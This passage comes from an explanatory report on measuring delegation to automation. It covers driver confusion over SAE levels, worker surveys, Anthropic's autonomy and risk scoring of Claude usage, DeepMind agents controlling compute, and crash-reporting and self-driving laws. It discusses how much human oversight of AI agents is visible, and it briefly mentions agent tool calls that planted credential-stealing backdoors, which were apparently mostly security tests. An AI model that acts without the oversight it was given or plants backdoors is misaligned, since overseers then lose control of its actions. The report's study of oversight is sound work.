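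### Whether drivers know their part

Drivers must watch the road at SAE level 2 but not at level 3, and a total based on these levels can mislead if drivers do not know this. In a J.D. Power survey of 4,000 US vehicle owners, people used the same three terms ("assisted driving", "driver assistance" and "semi-autonomous") for both levels, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (2022).

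A year earlier, J.D. Power had surveyed drivers with MIT researchers and a consumer education group, and Streetsblog USA covered the survey in *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021). An opinion piece on the same site, *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), objected that the survey depended on the exact wording of an engineering standard that drivers had never read. The objection is fair, since a driver who doesn't know the term "partial driving automation" may still know to watch the road.

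In *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (2018), Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving people a definition of each type of automation. They then asked which of four tasks the driver would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, and responding in an emergency. The team, from MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports, tested SAE's names and definitions against plainer ones of its own. The 292 drivers volunteered online and their average age was over 60, so they may not represent drivers in general.

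The drivers' average score was 2.77. The white paper reports the scores as out of five, but a shorter version, *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, reports the same scores as out of four. Ticking boxes at random would give an average of 2.5 out of five or 2 out of four, so the drivers did only somewhat better than guessing.

The plainer wording scored significantly higher than SAE's for two of the six types, significantly lower for two, and about the same for the other two. It did especially badly for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions, where the correct answer was that the person does none of the four tasks. The plainer definition mentioned "a limited set of use conditions", so some people who ticked "steer" may have been thinking of the roads where the system does not work.

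People understood the two ends of the scale best, so Seppelt and colleagues proposed just two categories for consumers: "driving", for any system designed with a driver in the seat, and "riding", for systems that can operate without one. They also objected on theoretical grounds that the SAE levels treat watching the road as separable from steering, when drivers who stop steering tend to monitor less well. Automation also adds work that the levels leave out, such as checking on the system, responding to its messages and deciding when to use it.

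The survey did not test the two new categories, though they are probably easier to understand than six. For a regulator, they would amount to an all-or-nothing count with a high threshold. In the earlier commute example, the car was at level 3 or above for 52% of the time, but only the automated parking, which took 3% of the time, would count as riding.

### Product names and first impressions

Drivers are more likely to know a system's brand name than its level. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Interviewers asked each driver about two product names, chosen at random from the names of five level 2 systems, without describing the systems.

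According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of drivers asked about Tesla's "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the groups of drivers are unlikely to explain the gap, but some people may have been responding to what they had heard about Autopilot rather than to the name itself.

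Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. This is a good reason not to use the 48% as an estimate of how owners behave, but a weaker reply to the claim that names create false expectations, since owners might still hold those expectations when they drive.

What people are first told about a driving system might affect how they understand it even after they have used it. In an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), researchers recruited 90 people who had never driven a car with a level 2 system, gave them differing information about one that had been given a fictitious name, and let them drive it. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* reports that many of the differences in their understanding and confidence persisted after the drive, and some grew. However, the participants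 drove the system only once, so they had much less experience with it than an owner has.

Drivers can also misjudge what the car is doing at a given moment. In a second study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz and asked whether its speed control and lane centering were active. Half had first received a short explanation of the dashboard icons. Most of the others struggled to tell when lane centering had stopped. Many in the trained group could tell that it had stopped but often didn't know why. A driver who misses the change may believe that the car is still steering and fail to take over.

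Two systems at the same level can also encourage different habits. Some level 2 systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let the driver and the system steer together. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to the first kind are less willing to put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. A single weight for level 2 would hide this difference. But the study compares drivers of different cars, so part of the difference could be due to who buys them.

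### The Human Agency Scale

Outside driving, researchers have asked people how work should be divided. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, did this with a Human Agency Scale, which runs in the opposite direction from most automation scales:

- **H1:** AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** AI needs minimal human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** The human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
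- **H4:** AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated tasks that they had done themselves. All 844 tasks could be done on a computer. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks by the level feasible with the AI of the time. Each group's level for a task was the one that most of its raters had chosen.

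The two groups' levels matched on 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected if both had picked among the five levels at random. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks and less on the remaining 25.6%. H3 was the workers' most common level in 47 occupations. The experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

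The survey asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as the levels workers want. A worker who would happily hand over a task but doubts that AI can do it would choose a high level. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28% of workers expressed concerns or negative feelings, most often because they did not trust AI's accuracy or capability. The gap between workers and experts therefore reflects both different wishes and different beliefs about the technology. A separate question asked how much workers wanted AI to do each task completely, and the average answer was favourable for 46.1% of tasks.

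The experts did not agree closely with each other either. At least two of them rated each task, with further reviews to keep their ratings close together, but Krippendorff's alpha for the levels was still 0.51, so some of the gap could come from noise in their ratings. The ratings are also out of date, because AI agents have become much more capable since early 2025.

What people want from automation also depends more on the person than on the task. In a statistical model of how much workers wanted AI to take over, differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the variation left after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. Tasks had at most about eight ratings each, on average. With eight independent ratings per task, differences between tasks would account for only about 30% of the variation in average scores (8 × 0.05 / (1 + 7 × 0.05)). When Shao and colleagues repeated the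 analysis on 238 tasks selected because workers agreed on them and their averages were unusual, the 5% rose to about 40%, but selecting tasks this way almost guarantees a higher figure.

Similarly, in the Microsoft survey, the type of task and the developers' measured traits and attitudes explained 7% of the variation in the level they would accept. Allowing for other differences between individual developers raised this to 49%. A regulator who set weights or limits by asking workers what they wanted could get quite different results with a different sample of workers.

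Neither survey recorded how the work was done. In 74% of the Microsoft answers, developers accepted nothing above level 3, where the AI's work takes effect only after they approve it. If their managers set every tool to act without approval, that figure could stay the same even though software would be making most of the decisions.

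## Autonomy scores from AI systems in use

Companies that run AI systems keep records of what users asked for and what the system then did, which surveys lack. An *autonomy score* rates how independently an AI system acted, and usually comes from an AI model that has read those records. Anthropic published three large measurements from such records in 2026. Two include scores on a numbered scale, while the third gives shares of decisions, which are closer to what a regulator would need.

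### Levels written for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a choice its designers make, separate from what the agent is capable of. They name their five levels after the user's role. At a bank, an agent that processes loan applications might work like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens to an application |
|---|---|---|
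| L1 | Operator | The officer gives every instruction; the agent fetches a record or drafts a letter when told to |
| L2 | Collaborator | The officer and the agent plan and work on the file together, and either can take over a part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the officer for advice or preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs the officer's consent for certain steps, such as paying out money |
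| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the officer can watch and switch it off |

At L3, the person is a consultant who advises an agent that decides, which reverses the roles in older lists such as Sheridan and Verplank's, where the computer advises at levels 2 to 4. The officer's influence then depends on which questions the agent asks. If it asks about the repayment period but never about the applicant's irregular income, the officer has no say on the income, which matters most.

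Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A regulator could enforce this cap without weighting the levels, because the cap depends only on their order. But the user often sets the level as much as the developer does. The AI Agent Index graded 30 products on a scale with the same two ends and gave most of them a range of levels. A certificate for L4 would therefore have to cover a product's settings.

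Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) adapted the SAE driving levels to AI agents. Their framework, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites, describes an agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Keeping generality separate is sensible because SAE's levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the car can drive. But like the four-stage model, the framework produces a profile rather than a single total. Driving is also a much better defined task than the work users may give a general-purpose agent.

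In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues assess an agent without running it. They score the code that turns an AI model into an agent, based on the agent's impact and the level of human oversight. The code can show that an agent must wait for approval before it sends money, but not whether its user approves every request within a second.

People may also permit an agent to do less than it could. Anthropic timed how long its programming agent, Claude Code, worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause.

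METR, a research group that tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they used in practice. This may well be right, but the size of the gap can't be found by comparing the 45 minutes the model ran with METR's figure, which is the time a person would need.

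D, the share of decisions delegated, depends only on which decisions the AI system is allowed to make. A new model may be able to decide every loan application at a bank, but D stays the same until the bank lets the model decide more of them.

### A million conversations scored from 1 to 5

The January 2026 measurement covers conversations from one week in November 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Claude read anonymised transcripts and rated how far each user had delegated decision-making to it, on a scale from 1 to 5. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a global average of 3.4 for 999,875 conversations.

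Requests about software development and requests for help with everyday life both had an average autonomy score of 3.5. People may still delegate more in one area than in the other, because the steps between scores may be unequal, as with the levels at firms A and B.

Appel and colleagues separately classify conversations as automation or augmentation. In automation, Claude completes a task with little back-and-forth or with feedback from the user as needed. In augmentation, the user learns, refines the work with Claude or asks for comments on it. The request "Translate this paragraph into French" is highly automated but low in autonomy, because Claude has few decisions to make.

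Measuring automation instead of autonomy can change which group appears to delegate more. About three quarters of traffic through the API, which companies use to connect their own software to Claude, counted as automation, compared with 45% of conversations on Claude.ai. Yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average.

In the formula for D, the translation would have a small size v, since little is at stake in the choice of words, and a weight w close to 1, since Claude makes nearly all of those choices. A low autonomy score doesn't separate size from weight, which matters when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a company asks Claude to translate 80 paragraphs, each with a score of 2, and to plan 20 product launches, each with a score of 5. The average is 2.6. If the staff went back to translating by hand, the average would rise to 5, even though they would be delegating less.

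That example also shows that all usage records leave out work done without AI. In the loan office with 1,000 applications, the software's records would cover the 300 automatic decisions and the 500 assisted ones, but not the 200 that officers decide by hand. With a middle weight of one half, D is 55%, but the records alone would give 550/800, or 69%. If officers then started getting recommendations on the remaining 200 files, D would rise to 65%, but the figure from the records would fall from 69% to 65%.

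Appel and colleagues found that countries with more Claude usage per person gave Claude less autonomy on average. People in those countries may be more cautious, or they may make many small requests in addition to larger ones, which would lower the average. Either way, a regulator who ranked countries by average autonomy score would put the countries with the most usage per person near the bottom.

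### Tool calls scored for autonomy and risk

The February study examined single actions rather than conversations. A *tool call* is one step that an agent takes through a tool, such as running code, searching a database or sending a message. Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its API traffic and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk. Low autonomy means the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions. A risk of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a risk of 10 means it could do substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

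| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks on whether a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Autonomy falls as risk rises in these five rows, but the rows come from a list of extreme cases and are not evidence of a general pattern. The same list includes software backdoors that steal access keys, with scores of 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many actions of this kind were security tests.

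Scoring risk separately from autonomy is an improvement for a regulator, who could use risk for v and autonomy for w. But Anthropic calls the scores comparative indicators, because it relied on Claude's general judgement and gave it no fixed criteria for each level. The scores are therefore better for comparing actions than for interpreting a single score, and it would be a mistake to multiply risk by autonomy and add up the results.

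The study also found that about 80% of the tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Its staff checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, it may count a customer's message as involvement when the agent is only sorting that message. If one in ten of the reports of involvement were wrong, the true figure for human involvement would be about 66%.

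The 73% figure can also understate human involvement, because a company may have staff who review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The figure is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the transcripts. It also includes every kind of involvement, from approving each step to typing the original request, so a regulator can't treat it as the share of actions that a person controlled.

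People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who tend to grant more independence, may assign more of the complex tasks. If complex tasks also matter more, counting every call equally understates delegation.

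Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to tasks that take many steps. A programming agent may edit files 60 times to repair one fault, while a customer service agent may need two calls to refuse a refund. The programming agent would appear 30 times as often in the sample. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, probably in part because its tasks take more steps.

Automation levels only partly describe how experienced users work in Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. New users let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. On the ten-level list, this is a move from level 5, where the computer acts only with approval, to about level 6 or 7. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a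 turn is the work that follows one message from the user).

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. About 91% of their turns had no interruption, and nobody knows how many of those turns they were watching. A levels-of-automation scale would record the loss of advance approval but miss the interruptions, while a count of interruptions alone would suggest that people had become more involved.

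### Shares of decisions in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures delegation by counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, an AI model lists the meaningful decisions and sorts them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). The model then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

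Suppose a restaurant owner asks Claude for a booking page. The owner decides that the page should exist, that customers must pay a deposit, and that the job is finished when a test booking works. Claude decides to add reminder emails. The owner has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. If the owner also picks the programming language and Claude makes the other four execution decisions, the owner has made 20% of the execution decisions.

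On average across the real sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest.

These figures are also averages, but they do not depend on how any levels are spaced. They are shares of decisions, so 80% is twice 40%, and there are no level numbers to change. The method divides a shared task into smaller parts. The booking page as a whole would fall somewhere in the middle of a levels-of-automation scale and would need a middle weight. The method instead treats it as nine decisions, with a weight of 1 for each of the five made by Claude and 0 for each of the four made by the owner.

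Planning and execution differ from the stages in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model because both consist of choices, broad ones in planning and detailed ones in execution. But reporting them separately has the same advantage as a profile that gives each stage its own level of automation. A regulator can say that people make most of the broad choices and Claude makes most of the detailed ones without deciding how many detailed choices equal a broad one.

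Anthropic also counted Claude's actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, so the number of actions is related to who makes the decisions. In typical sessions, a prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12, but the experts did not necessarily give up more control. For example, an accountant who specifies exactly which rules a program must enforce may set off a long series of actions while leaving Claude few important decisions.

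#### What counts as one decision

The shares depend on how finely the rater divides the work. Suppose a session has ten planning decisions, of which Claude makes three, and ten execution decisions, of which it makes eight. Claude's overall share is 11 out of 20, or 55%. If the rater split every execution decision into four smaller ones, Claude would make 3 + 32 = 35 decisions out of 50, or 70%. The separate shares for planning and execution would stay at 30% and 80%, which is a good reason to report them separately. But they would also change if the rater divided Claude's decisions more finely than the user's.

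Averaging over sessions also gives a short session the same weight as a long one. If a user makes both planning decisions in one session and 8 of 20 in another, the average of the two shares is 70%, but the user made only 10 of the 22 decisions, or 45%. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who wanted the second would have to add up the decisions across sessions.

A count of decisions also does not show how much each one matters. Choosing a variable name and choosing to delete a customer database are both execution decisions. The regulator would still need to weight them, and a risk score from 1 to 10 could not supply the weights because it does not show how many minor decisions equal a serious one.

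Some decisions remain shared even when the work is divided very finely. In the February study, Claude's most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user picks the option Claude lists first, the classifier has to credit the whole decision to one of them, even though Claude influenced the list and the user could have picked another option. The loan officer's recommendation raised the same problem on a larger scale, but the weight given to a recommendation is now part of the rater's judgement, where a regulator can't easily inspect it.

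The sample leaves out non-interactive use, in which programs run Claude without a person taking part in the session. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. If it made up a third of all sessions, and Claude made 90% of the planning decisions in them, Claude's average share of planning would be 50% rather than 30%. A company could also move work from interactive to non-interactive use, and the published shares would not reflect the change.

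### Claude as the rater

In all three studies an AI model rated the transcripts, which is the only practical way to classify a million of them while keeping them private. The checks on these ratings were limited. For the January scores, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of chats, which Anthropic had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. They found that Claude rated autonomy substantially better if it reasoned in writing first. Their standard was "directional accuracy", meaning that higher scores should generally go with more autonomy even if individual scores differ from a person's.

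In the June study, Anthropic compared its classifications with automatic records of each session. Over 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is a useful check on the type of work, but no automatic record shows who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, but the two models could make the same errors. Human labelling was impractical because many sessions are too long and complex.

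Random errors would pull such shares towards 50% rather than cancel out. If the rater gave 10% of decisions to the wrong party, a true share of 30% would appear as 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), and a true share of 80% would appear as 74%. Planning and execution would therefore look more alike than they are. Errors in favour of one party could have a larger effect. For instance, a rater that missed brief corrections by users would overstate Claude's part in every session.

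Replacing the rater can also create a false trend. If the new rater's error rate were 5% instead of 10%, the measured share of execution would rise from 74% to 77% with no change in actual delegation. A change of rater may have affected Anthropic's earlier figures. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users handed over a task with minimal back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Between the last two measurements, Anthropic changed the rating model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It says that such changes tend to have modest effects and suggests that new product features encouraged people to collaborate more. A regulator could separate the two explanations by having the old and new models rate the same conversations.

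A company that measures its own product with its own model also has an interest in the result. That alone is no reason to dismiss the figures, since Anthropic published several of the weaknesses described here, including the one that makes its 73% look too high. But a regulator who based a tax or a limit on the shares would need an outside rater. Human raters would not automatically be a better standard, since those in *DelegationBench* disagreed with one another. A reasonable test would have several people independently list and attribute the decisions in a few hundred sessions, with the users' consent, and then compare the model's disagreements with them to their disagreements with each other.

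### Code changes at Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research, but that humans remain involved and the research as a whole has not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports Google DeepMind's figure that about 88% of its developers' code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The other 12% or so therefore went ahead without human steering, although someone may have reviewed them.

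A different threshold gives a much larger number. AI generates 75% of new code across Google, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. The two figures differ in coverage, since one concerns changes at DeepMind and the other new code at the whole company. If both applied to the same work, they would play the same part as the loan office's 30% and 80%, and the delegated share would be

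D = 0.12 + 0.63w

where w is the weight for code that AI writes under human direction. With a weight of one half, D would be about 44%.

The 75% figure can't rise much further, so it will soon stop reflecting changes in delegation. If AI wrote all the code, the figure would stay at 100% even as developers went from directing every change to directing none. The 12% figure has more room to rise, but the remaining 88% ranges from developers who write most of a change to those who type a single instruction. A shift from the first to the second would leave the 12% unchanged. Counting the planning and execution decisions within each change would reveal that shift.

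The amount of code is also a poor measure of size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Length can also distort AI's share of the code. If people and AI each write half of a program's functions, but AI takes 100 lines for a function that a person would write in 50, AI's share of the lines is 67%.

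DeepMind has since delegated decisions that figures about code do not cover. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, based on an interview with the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu, that DeepMind's agents now control part of its computing budget and choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. Computing time would be a convenient measure of how much is delegated, because an experiment that uses twice as much costs about twice as much, but DeepMind has not disclosed what share the agents control.

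## Laws that use levels and laws that avoid them

Most of the best-known laws on automated cars, ships and decisions set a threshold and attach duties to everything above it. None of them weights delegation by level and adds it up. Lawmakers don't need weights to set a threshold, but a threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it.

### Crash reports in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, orders named carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) takes its definitions of the levels from SAE's 2021 edition and sets different rules for different levels.

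| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Otherwise, property damage of more than $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |

The order does not cover levels 0 and 1. Suppose a robotaxi and a car using a level 2 system each hit a parked van, and each crash causes $3,000 of damage but no injuries, towing or airbag deployment. Only the robotaxi's crash has to be reported. The order therefore covers level 2 only partially, without giving it a fractional weight.

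According to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies sometimes reported level 2 systems as level 3 to 5 systems, and vice versa, under earlier versions of the order. They made these mistakes even though they were classifying their own products and only had to choose between two categories.

As under SAE's standard, adding a test driver does not lower a prototype's level, which depends on what its maker intends.

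Verification is harder for level 2 because many level 2 cars cannot record or transmit the details of a crash. Most belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. A company whose cars send crash data automatically may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on complaints. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drive. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without distances, nobody can tell whether this record figure means that the systems became more dangerous or that people used them more.

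NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Even with these penalties, the order produces a list of crashes and doesn't measure delegated driving.

### One system with two descriptions

US policy has largely let manufacturers decide which level of automation their vehicles have. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that the federal government made them responsible for determining the level in 2016, and that NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed. A company that declares level 2 has fewer crashes to report, needs no autonomous-vehicle permit in California and can hold the driver responsible for watching the road. But it also has an incentive to make the car seem more automated to customers, because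 a car that seems to drive itself is easier to sell.

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software shows both incentives. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never*, customers could pay $10,000 for it in advance, and many people expected it to reach level 3. In January 2021 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. But Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported that Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the software would remain a level 2 feature even after its full release. After a call with Tesla that March, the DMV wrote in a memo that a tweet by Musk did "not match engineering reality" (Insurance Journal, 2021).

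The level 2 label was probably accurate at the time. Tesla's letters listed things that the software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and debris on the road. The DMV reached the same conclusion after holding several demonstrations and consulting experts at UC Berkeley, according to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*.

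Tesla's promise about the finished product is more revealing, because the company could not know how well the software would drive years later but could decide to keep requiring drivers to supervise it. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) confirms that the system is still at level 2. If one of these owners also used it for 95% of the distance they drove, their delegated share of driving would be 0% if only levels 3 and above counted, and 47.5% if level 2 had a weight of 0.5.

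California challenged the names of Tesla's driving systems, not their level of automation. In November 2023, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a decision against Tesla. A judge had proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV gave it 60 days to stop using the term "Autopilot".

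Tesla complied in its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), and had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It also sued to overturn the ruling (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In Europe, it renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections but kept "Full Self-Driving" in the United States (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

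More than two years passed between the DMV's accusations and Tesla's compliance, although both sides agreed that the cars were not autonomous. A dispute about a system's level of automation could well take longer, because the regulator would also have to prove what the system can do or what its maker intends.

### California's power to decide the level

California has since given its regulator broader grounds to disagree with manufacturers about a vehicle's level. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that replaced the existing ones in April. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* keeps the threshold at level 3 but lets the department use "any relevant information" to decide whether a vehicle is above it. The examples include demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media sources,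 so an executive's public claims could count as evidence.

The wording still leaves room for dispute. One sentence defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable of operating" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The next covers vehicles that can meet the definition of levels 3 to 5 or are "designed with the goal" of doing so. A company whose software is meant to reach level 4 but cannot yet drive unsupervised could argue that its vehicles don't meet the definition in the first sentence, while the department could cite the second.

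Other states use the same threshold. Nevada Legislature's *NRS 482A.030* applies to vehicles designed to function at levels 3 to 5. Iowa Legislature's *761—380.2(321) Definitions* (2025) calls vehicles at these levels "driverless-capable", even though a person must be ready to drive at level 3. Iowa, California and NHTSA all refer specifically to SAE's 2021 edition. This prevents their definitions from changing unexpectedly, but if SAE publishes a new edition, engineers and regulators could end up using the same numbers with different meanings.

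California also changed what companies must report from tests. They used to report every time the automated system was switched off, even when the test driver was only being careful. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these "disengagement" reports did not provide meaningful information about safety. Companies now report a takeover only if a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably.

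The change makes sense for safety, since a cautious company no longer looks worse than a reckless one. But it is worse for measuring delegation, because the other 950 takeovers also returned driving to a person. Companies must also now judge which takeovers were due to a malfunction, and they can do so in their own favour.

### The argument that levels are a liability

*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, criticises US regulators for adopting the levels at all. It begins with Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention to the road, despite the car's warnings.

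Level 2 makes this defence easy because the driver must both watch the road and judge when the system is no longer suitable. The article compares this to working with a teammate who is the only one with the instructions, where you may have to finish the job without notice and any failure is your fault.

The article then applies a legal test under which a designer can be liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine attentively for long periods. A crash caused by an inattentive supervisor is therefore foreseeable, and assigning supervision to the driver does not excuse the manufacturer.

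This argument against the manufacturers is stronger than the one against the scale. According to the article, all five fatal Tesla crashes up to that point involved level 2 systems. But few systems in cars on sale were above level 2, so the crashes do not show that the classification made driving more dangerous. A carmaker could leave the driver with the same impossible job without mentioning a level. Under its own terms, SAE's standard sets no requirements, although laws that refer to it attach duties to its categories.

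The article gives regulators who measure delegation a reason not to base the weights on legal responsibility. The law may hold a level 2 driver responsible for the whole journey even when the car does nearly all the steering and braking and the driver has stopped watching. A weight based on responsibility would then be 0.

### Britain's single test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

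In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended a single test to draw a clear legal line between features that assist a driver and features that drive, because this distinction determines who is responsible. A person who still has to watch the road remains the driver, while one who doesn't should not face prosecution for the way the car drives. Six levels would be of little use here, since a court needs to know only whether a feature was assisting the driver or driving.

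The line does not exactly follow the boundary between two SAE levels, because a level 3 feature could pass or fail depending on whether it is safe without the user monitoring it. The Law Commissions also wanted a self-driving car to reduce the danger, at least by stopping, if the user ignored a request to take over. This would cover the case where nobody is controlling a level 3 car.

Under the Act, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving, so the maker's description is not enough. This provides certainty, but it requires the government to assess each vehicle's safety before people use it.

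Even with a single test, carmakers still have an incentive to stay below the threshold for authorisation. They can do so by requiring the driver to watch, however well the software drives. The Act limits the benefit by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Much of the system still depends on detailed regulations, and the government has aimed to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027.

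### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, started with a graded scale. For a review of its existing rules that began in 2018, it defined four degrees of autonomy:

1. The crew on board operate the ship with the help of automated processes, some of which may run unsupervised at times.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with a crew on board.
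3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no crew on board.
4. The ship's own system makes decisions and acts by itself.

These degrees mix the amount of automation with the location of the people. A ship steered remotely from an office is at degree 3, although it may delegate no decisions to a machine. A ship with an unsupervised autopilot and a full crew is at degree 1. Assigning higher weights to higher degrees would therefore count distance from the ship as delegation.

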